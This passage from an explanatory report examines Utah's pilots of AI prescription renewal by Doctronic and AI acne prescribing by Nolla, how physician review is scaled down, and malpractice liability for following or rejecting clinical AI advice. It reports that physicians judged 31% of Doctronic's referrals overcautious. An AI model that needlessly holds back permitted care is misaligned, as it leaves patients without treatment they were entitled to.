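Doctronic signed its agreement in October 2025, and the state announced the service the following January. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out these steps:

1. The patient opens an account and proves their identity through an outside service.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software matches the name on it to the patient.
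3. The software checks a national prescription database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a physician.
4. The chatbot asks about the condition, how well the drug works, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any laboratory tests the patient should have had.
5. The software renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the request to a physician.

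The chatbot can't prescribe a new drug or change a dose. Its list of about 190 drugs covers conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma, and leaves out controlled substances and injections. A renewal costs $4, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review).

The agreement covers Utah residents and gives no minimum age. The list includes asthma medicines that children take, such as albuterol and montelukast. But the name on the bottle has to match the person who proved their identity, so most parents probably can't renew a young child's inhaler.

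### What a renewal leaves out

A renewal relies on the assessment of whoever prescribed the drug before. The chatbot can ask what has changed since then, but it can't detect a change that the patient hasn't noticed. High blood pressure, for example, usually causes no symptoms. When someone renews lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, a pharmacist can measure their blood pressure but Doctronic can't (Drug Topics, 2026). Declining kidney function may also cause no symptoms until late, and detecting it takes a blood test.

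A renewal visit also lets a clinician notice other problems. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash, and the clinician then has to work out whether the drug is causing it. The paediatrician in Hangzhou heard the boy's crackles when his mother had come mainly to collect medicine, and a service that saved her the trip would also have removed that examination.

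The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy largely accepts the point about missing information. Its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) lists what a full medical record could add, including blood pressure trends and kidney tests. The office also concedes that such information matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats.

The defence of the chatbot is that ordinary renewals often involve no examination either. In many practices, a covering clinician works through a queue of requests with little individual review. A Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill, usually of 30 days, without asking the prescriber. This argument is strong because it compares the chatbot with the care patients actually get. The comparison with emergency refills is weaker, because they are a stopgap and come from a pharmacist who may know the patient and can take a blood pressure.

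The office also argues that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But in the same memo it proposes laboratory checks for several drugs that were on the list. Patients taking the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban, or the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, see a physician after about 90 days and then twice a year, and need current blood results on file. Patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a blood pressure check at a 90-day visit.

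These proposals would bring back the examination at intervals suited to each drug, which seems a better safeguard than having a physician reread the chatbot's questions and answers. The original agreement limits refills between visits to a clinician, but it accepts telehealth visits, where a doctor, like the chatbot, can't measure blood pressure unless the patient has a cuff at home.

The office recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records or have a free telehealth visit, and that it record why patients decline. It rejected a strict requirement partly because an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

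### Doctronic's first results

Utah has published results from the pilot's first five months. Doctronic recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

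The physicians judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered, so their agreement shows that the software reasons much as they do from the same answers. The vignette trials measured the same thing. This agreement can't show whether a patient's blood pressure had risen. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that the state told its medical licensing board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, so part of the 9% probably reflects ordinary differences between doctors.

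That 9% will matter more once physicians stop checking every renewal. At these rates, Doctronic would recommend 720 renewals out of 1,000 requests, and a physician would want more information about roughly 65 of them. In the pilot's final phase, those 65 would go straight to the pharmacy. A monthly review of 5–10% of renewals would catch only three to six of them, after the patients had received the drug. Utah can use sampling to detect whether the software is getting worse, but sampling does little to protect an individual patient.

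Most of those 65 renewals might well be harmless. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that the state had received no reports of a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements it analysed as minor-to-moderate risks at most. The state also said it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had left most of those measurements for later phases. Separately, outside researchers have got unsafe drug advice from an AI prescribing service.

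The evidence before launch came from 500 urgent-care telehealth cases, in which Doctronic compared its system with clinicians and reported that the treatment plans matched in 99.2%. Deciding how to treat a new complaint is a different task from noticing that an old prescription has become unsuitable. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told AP that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the service opened.

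### Nolla: a first prescription from a face scan

Nolla opened to patients on 5 October 2026. Patients pay about $5 a month, give their medical history and photograph their face in different lighting, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The software grades the acne from clear to severe, then uses the grade and the patient's answers to select a treatment, HealthDay (2026) reports. It can prescribe only eight medicines, all applied to the skin. Patients then check in weekly, and those who aren't improving go to a clinician.

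Nolla accepts only adults. The software must also turn away or refer anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding, has severe acne, or has a condition that makes the drugs unsuitable. It may not prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug.

Nolla has more authority than Doctronic because it makes the diagnosis and starts the treatment. But it also has better information about the disease, because good photographs of acne capture much of what a doctor would see, while Doctronic relies on a questionnaire and measures nothing. The likely side effects of acne treatment are redness, dryness and peeling, and there is usually time to change a wrong choice. If software is to prescribe without an examination, starting with mild acne is much safer than starting with blood thinners.

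The scan still covers less than a skin examination, in which a dermatologist can feel for lumps beneath the surface, look at the patient's back and perhaps notice a suspicious mole. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, argues that letting software handle basic acne frees dermatologists to treat melanoma. That is reasonable, but some people learn they have melanoma only because they saw a dermatologist about something else. The software also relies on the patient to report a pregnancy, as doctors usually do.

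Fadul hopes to treat patients from the age of 13 if the data support it. Many people with acne are teenagers, but the pilot excludes them, so it can't supply those data. Nolla would need a separate test, as the makers of the eye software did.

### How physician review shrinks

Doctronic and Nolla both start with a physician checking every prescription and end with a sample.

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
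|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | None given | 18 |
| Review before the pharmacy receives the prescription | First 250 patients in the original agreement; now the first 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs | First 100 patients |
| Review afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Final stage | 5–10% of renewals, monthly | At least 10% of prescriptions, monthly |
| Latest reported stage | First, in July 2026 | First, at launch in October 2026 |
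| Reported results | Five months of agreement rates | The company's own tests |

Counting Doctronic's prescriptions by drug group is an improvement because, under the original terms, 250 uneventful renewals of allergy tablets and cholesterol drugs could have ended advance review for blood thinners. The 12-month agreement expired in October 2026, and the office must approve any continuation.

Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Nolla's 12-month period began when it opened to customers. According to the state, two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. To leave that stage, a company must show at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed exclusions. Nolla reported agreement above 96% in its internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions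 For Acne In This US State*.

A hundred patients are too few to reliably reveal uncommon mistakes. If the software made a dangerous error in 1 patient in 200, physicians reviewing the first 100 patients would have a 61% chance of seeing none. After 500 reviews, that chance would fall to 8%, but 400 of those patients would already have received their prescriptions. That may be acceptable for acne creams, but it would be much harder to accept for drugs that can cause internal bleeding.

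### The licensing board's objection

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter on 20 April 2026 asking the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, because patients may otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told AP that patients' conditions have often changed when he sees them after six months. A patient on a blood thinner, for example, may have developed a stomach ulcer.

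The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. They also pointed out that the board's role is advisory.

The reply answers the objection only for the first phase, and the board was clearly worried about what would follow. Even in the first phase, the physician reads a questionnaire and doesn't reassess the patient in person. But if clinicians often approve renewals from a queue, the board is asking for more than many practices provide. The board's position would be stronger if it named the drugs and intervals for which reassessment matters most, as the policy office did a few weeks later.

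The protest had some effect. The state removed flecainide, for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, for headaches, from Doctronic's list. The board set up a working group that meets regularly with the policy office. Nolla met with the board before being approved, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

### Patients who might otherwise get nothing

Supporters argue that many patients would otherwise get no care. Most Utah counties are short of primary care doctors. The policy memo cites an estimate that links missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* gives Nolla's figures for acne: patients wait an average of 61 days for a dermatologist, 11 counties have none, and only about 10% of people with acne ever see one.

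This is the same argument that justified eye screening in the diabetes clinic, and it depends just as much on what patients would otherwise do. Doctronic can't help anyone who has never had a prescription, and people also stop taking drugs because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness. Some people with acne who never see a dermatologist get treatment from a family doctor or buy it over the counter.

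The policy office acknowledges that it doesn't know how people who choose Doctronic differ from other patients. Both companies could ask every user whether they have a doctor and what they would have done without the service. The answers wouldn't be perfect, but they would show whether the software mostly replaces an examination or fills a gap in treatment.

### The federal regulator's absence

States license the people who practise medicine, while the FDA regulates medical devices. Doctronic's chatbot advises patients directly and Nolla's app analyses photographs, so both look like devices under the FDA's guidance, although the agency doesn't enforce its rules for some patient software.

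In January, the FDA said Doctronic's programme fell outside its purview. In July, an FDA spokesperson told AP that the agency had authorised no AI chatbots, and Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had asked for permission. Zach Boyd, who runs Utah's policy office, says the state handles what falls under its own authority and leaves the FDA to work out its own role. As a result, software that prescribes for Utah patients has faced less federal scrutiny than the eye software, which only refers patients to a specialist.

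Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* describes a bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, that would let AI prescribe FDA-approved drugs under federal safeguards, but only where state law also allows it.

### Licensing a company, a function or a physician

Utah's agreements are temporary, and the office can end one at any time. The Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, favours medical AI and wants states to grant lasting licences instead. Legislators introduced earlier versions of its model bill in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither passed.

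Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes the latest version, from September. A state would license a company as a new kind of healthcare provider, whose AI could diagnose, treat and prescribe without a human supervising each case. A new company would get a provisional licence for two years, then a full one if its AI performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state didn't decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically get the provisional licence on its own sworn statement. Any rule that materially restricted what these companies could do would need approval from two-thirds of an advisory board appointed by the governor.

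In November 2026, the AMA adopted the opposite position, that AI can't be licensed as a physician. Its October framework for agentic AI uses "licensure" only to mean permission to perform a defined clinical function. Under that approach, a state could let Nolla's software treat mild acne without implying that it could treat anything else.

The Cicero bill doesn't call AI a physician, so a legislature could accept the AMA's wording and still license a company whose software does a physician's work. In practice, the two positions differ on how much one approval should cover and who has to prove what. The AMA wants evidence for each function before the AI gets authority over it. Under the Cicero bill, a company could start treating patients before anyone had checked its evidence if the regulator was slow or understaffed.

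Cicero's director for health policy, Adam Meier, says that opposition to medical AI comes mainly from doctors' economic fears. Doctors do have a financial interest in keeping competitors out, which is a fair reason not to give their boards a veto. But the bill's terms favour AI companies just as clearly, and doctors' motives don't change the medical risks, such as the danger of giving a blood thinner to a patient with an ulcer.

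The bill's performance standard could be demanding if a state applied it properly. A reasonably prudent clinician who sees a coughing three-year-old listens to the child's chest, so a company that treated such children from a typed history should fail. But the company might pass easily if the state compared its AI with doctors reading the same typed history.

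## Liability for following or rejecting AI advice

The Cicero bill's standard of a reasonably prudent provider closely resembles the one courts already apply to doctors in negligence claims. A patient who sues must show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and caused harm by doing so. The standard of care is what a reasonable clinician would have done in the same situation. A doctor's mistake is therefore not negligent if a reasonable colleague could have made it too.

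### Exposed either way

Suppose software suggests asthma for a coughing three-year-old, and a doctor prescribes a nebuliser without listening to the chest. If the child has pneumonia, the parents can argue that a reasonable doctor would have listened, and the software's advice is a poor defence. Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can’t get you out of a medical malpractice claim*, written from an insurance perspective, warns that following AI doesn't automatically meet the standard of care, and that a doctor who skips a physical examination on an AI's advice could face severe liability.

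Now suppose the software suggests pneumonia. The doctor listens carefully to the child's chest, hears nothing unusual and decides against an X-ray, but the software was right. The doctor may have done nothing wrong, since about half the children with pneumonia in the Nepalese study had no crackles. But the parents' lawyer can show the court that the software had suggested the correct diagnosis before the child went home.

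Medical Protection, a UK organisation that defends doctors against claims, calls this a "bind". *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) quotes its warning that doctors who follow bad advice risk becoming the "liability sink", the obvious target for a damages claim, even though they have little control over how the software reaches its conclusions.

Courts see a skewed sample of disagreements between doctors and AI software. When a doctor correctly overrules a false alarm, the patient isn't harmed and has no reason to sue. A claim for rejecting AI advice normally arises only when the advice was right, so the software will tend to look more reliable in court than it is on the ward.

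Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) notes that the standard of care may come to include AI. In a 2026 AMA survey, 81% of physicians said they used AI professionally, but most commonly to summarise research and write notes, so the survey is weak evidence that a reasonable doctor would consult AI about a diagnosis.

### What mock jurors decided

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, Axios, 23 November 2026) reported that disagreeing with AI could make doctors more likely to lose a malpractice case. Michael Bernstein and colleagues had already published the main study behind the article in NEJM AI in June 2025.

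*Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers presented more than 1,300 members of the public with two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in the brain, and in the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in the chest and the patient died. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One didn't mention AI, while the others varied whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether participants learned its error rate.

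The same team published a second experiment in March 2026. Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes how 282 people read about the same missed brain bleed, which the AI had correctly flagged. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist looked both before and after getting the AI's result. The radiologist saw no bleed in either version.

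| What participants read about the brain bleed | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| **2025 experiment** | |
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |
| **2026 experiment** | |
| The AI found the bleed, and the radiologist read the scan once | Nearly 75% |
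| The AI found the bleed, and the radiologist read the scan before and after the AI's result | 53% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the case, and only the description of the AI and the radiologist's work changed. Compared with no AI, a correct AI result raised the share of participants siding with the patient by about 17 percentage points, while an AI that made the same mistake as the radiologist lowered that share by only about 6. For a doctor who wants to avoid losing a lawsuit, contradicting the software therefore adds more risk than its agreement removes.

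Reading the scan twice seems to have removed most of that penalty. 53% of participants still found against the radiologist, close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments. The result gives doctors a legal reason to form a judgement first, consult the AI, and then look again, even though the second reading didn't help the imaginary patient. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether reading twice would also reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality.

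Bettelheim also reports that fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when they had data on the AI's error rate. Bernstein thinks people otherwise tend to treat AI as "magic" that gets everything right. That explains the result well when the AI contradicts the radiologist. When both missed the bleed, participants may instead have reasoned that if the software rarely misses one, this bleed must have been hard to see.

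### What a real court might do

These experiments measure how people react to a written case. In a real trial, expert witnesses would argue about whether a reasonable radiologist would have seen the bleed, lawyers would challenge them, and the jurors would deliberate. Any of these could shrink or enlarge the effect of the AI's result. In England and Wales, a judge decides clinical negligence claims without a jury, so the percentages are an even weaker guide to outcomes there.

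Real cases are hard to study because most settle privately and the rest can take years, according to Penn State Health News. But expectations about jurors can still affect settlements. A hospital's lawyers may well offer more money if they expect a jury to give a lot of weight to an ignored alert.

The experiments also used scans, which an expert can review years later. In a claim about a physical examination, such as listening to a child's chest, the court has to rely on the notes and on what people remember. Neither experiment included a doctor who followed the AI without examining the patient, so they did not measure how jurors would judge that.

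*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites experts who say there are few established precedents on how AI might change malpractice liability in a field such as radiology. It also describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. That outcome doesn't settle whether a doctor is negligent for rejecting a correct output after a proper examination.

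Medical bodies want doctors to have the final say because this should protect patients, but the Alabama case shows that a developer can use the same arrangement to avoid paying when its software fails.

Patients may have difficulty suing developers in England and Wales too. Under product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for harm from a defective product even if the patient can't prove carelessness. Phillips explains that courts have held that software is not a "product" under the relevant Act, so the law generally covers AI only when it is built into a physical product. She adds that the position isn't entirely settled and that the Law Commission plans to review it.

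### Authority, information and the ability to prevent harm

The AMA published a brief on liability for clinical AI on 29 October 2026. Nonalgorithmic quotes its test, under which responsibility depends on "each party's authority, access to information, and ability to prevent or mitigate harm". Developers are responsible for what they design and build, health systems for where and how they use the AI, and physicians for the clinical judgement they can meaningfully exercise.

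The AMA argues that doctors shouldn't have to be the safeguard against harm from AI when so much of its development and use is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Its brief also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). These clauses make one party cover another's losses, so they can move the cost of a software error away from the company that made the software.

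If a hospital's system sends the software yesterday's blood results and the software calls a sick child low-risk, the doctor may have no way of knowing about the error, but the hospital controls the connection and could have tested it. If the software calls the child low-risk because nobody counted the child's breaths, the doctor had the authority to examine the child and could have found the problem. The test works fairly well in these cases, and it is more useful than a general statement that the doctor bears final responsibility because it depends on what the doctor could have found out.

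The phrase "meaningfully exercise" also matters. A doctor who has to approve an output every minute can't examine each patient, and the AMA's test would place much of the responsibility on the hospital that set that pace. The brief has no legal force, but some legislators are moving in a similar direction. *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws* (Pitts and Hennessy, 2026) reports that new California laws will hold hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, accountable for how AI behaves in patient care.

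### Protection for doctors who decline

On 9 November the AMA's House of Delegates adopted a policy seeking laws to protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline to follow its recommendation, NewsBreak reports. When a defective product harms a patient, the AMA wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable instead of the physician. Bettelheim adds that the AMA wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance, and organisations that require doctors to use a particular product to be responsible for harmful errors that result. In 2023, by contrast, the AMA asked for physicians' liability to be limited in line with existing law, according to Medical Economics.

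One objection is that the policy would protect doctors who ignore correct advice, as they often did in the dermatology trial by Chanda and colleagues. If the JAMA viewpoint is correct that AI alone will usually reason better than doctors, the law would protect the worse decision.

If the law protects a doctor who rejected correct AI advice, the patient may get no compensation for an avoidable injury. The vendor wouldn't be liable either, because its product wasn't defective.

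But a doctor can catch the software's mistakes only if they can disagree with it without much legal risk. A doctor who accepts every output for fear of a lawsuit adds nothing to it. The law could also protect disagreement without protecting careless medicine, by treating the rejection of an AI recommendation as not negligent in itself while leaving patients free to show that the doctor examined them badly or had no sensible reason for the decision. This version seems right and largely answers the objection. Complete immunity for anyone who declines AI advice would be much harder to defend.

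The AMA also wants physicians protected from liability when a tool they used as intended injures a patient. To be exempt from FDA regulation, software must be intended for professionals who don't rely primarily on its recommendations. A doctor who prescribes on the recommendation of such software without examining the patient arguably isn't using it as intended, and shouldn't get the protection.

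The meaning of "defective" will also cause disputes. Sepsis models miss many cases even when they work as designed, so a single missed case wouldn't show that a model was defective. A patient would probably need evidence that the software performed worse than its maker had stated, or that the maker had hidden a known weakness. That evidence will be hard to get unless someone monitors the software's performance. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for this monitoring, while the device makers' trade group opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

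### A feverish child and a high-risk output

A two-year-old arrives at an emergency department with a fever, and the software flags her as at high risk of sepsis. About 2% of the children it flags develop sepsis, as with the paediatric models.

The doctor finds her alert and drinking, with warm hands, a soft neck, and normal breathing for her age. If such an examination has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 (an invented figure) and the software hasn't already used these findings, her chance falls to about 0.8%. The doctor decides against antibiotics, keeps her in the department, and plans to examine her again in two hours.

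Among 1,000 children like her, the doctor would be right to withhold antibiotics from about 992. The other eight would develop sepsis, and any lawsuit would come from their families. In court, the software's warning would seem to have clearly predicted the sepsis.

If the notes say only "viral illness, alert dismissed", the doctor has little evidence that dismissing the warning was reasonable. The family's lawyer can suggest that the doctor did so without examining the child, and the doctor may not remember one feverish toddler from three years earlier. A better record, written at the time, would give the child's breathing rate, heart rate, temperature, circulation and alertness. It would note that the doctor had seen the high-risk output, explain why the findings outweighed it, and state when the next examination was due. Bizcommunity also advises doctors to record why they agreed or disagreed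 with the software and what they did next.

This record lets an expert judge the decision on what the doctor knew at the time. It might also help the child, because a colleague who sees that her breathing rate has risen from 28 to 44 will know she is getting worse. But a record doesn't make up for a poor examination. If it shows cold hands and a drowsy child, it will help the family's case, as it should. As in Nairobi, notes are also imperfect proof that anyone checked.

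The published error rate would also help. A jury may see the doctor's decision differently if it knows that 98 of every 100 high-risk outputs are false alarms. The hospital would need figures from its own patients.

### When advice becomes an order

Suppose the doctor hears that a colleague was sued after overriding an alert. On the next shift, another child with a high-risk output looks just as healthy, but the doctor orders blood tests and antibiotics anyway. Bernstein calls this overcorrection "defensive medicine" and worries that it will raise costs and make patients anxious. His co-author Grayson Baird told Penn State Health News that radiologists already have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because a mistaken disagreement "will be used against you".

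If the doctor does this for all 1,000 children, 992 will receive antibiotics they don't need. The hospital may still call the output "advice", and the doctor may still examine every child, but the exam findings can no longer prevent treatment. A busy doctor then has less reason to examine carefully. Melissa Beebe, the UC Davis nurse, was in much the same position when she followed an alert she thought was wrong.

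Hospitals can reduce this pressure without waiting for new laws. A written policy could let a clinician override a high-risk output after examining the patient, provided they record their findings and reasons and set a time to examine the patient again. Clinicians would need enough time to do this, and Bettelheim questions whether radiologists will have time to double-check AI results. The hospital should also review overrides that turned out to be correct. If it investigates only the ones that went wrong, staff will learn to protect themselves by agreeing with the software, even when doing so doesn't make the child safer.
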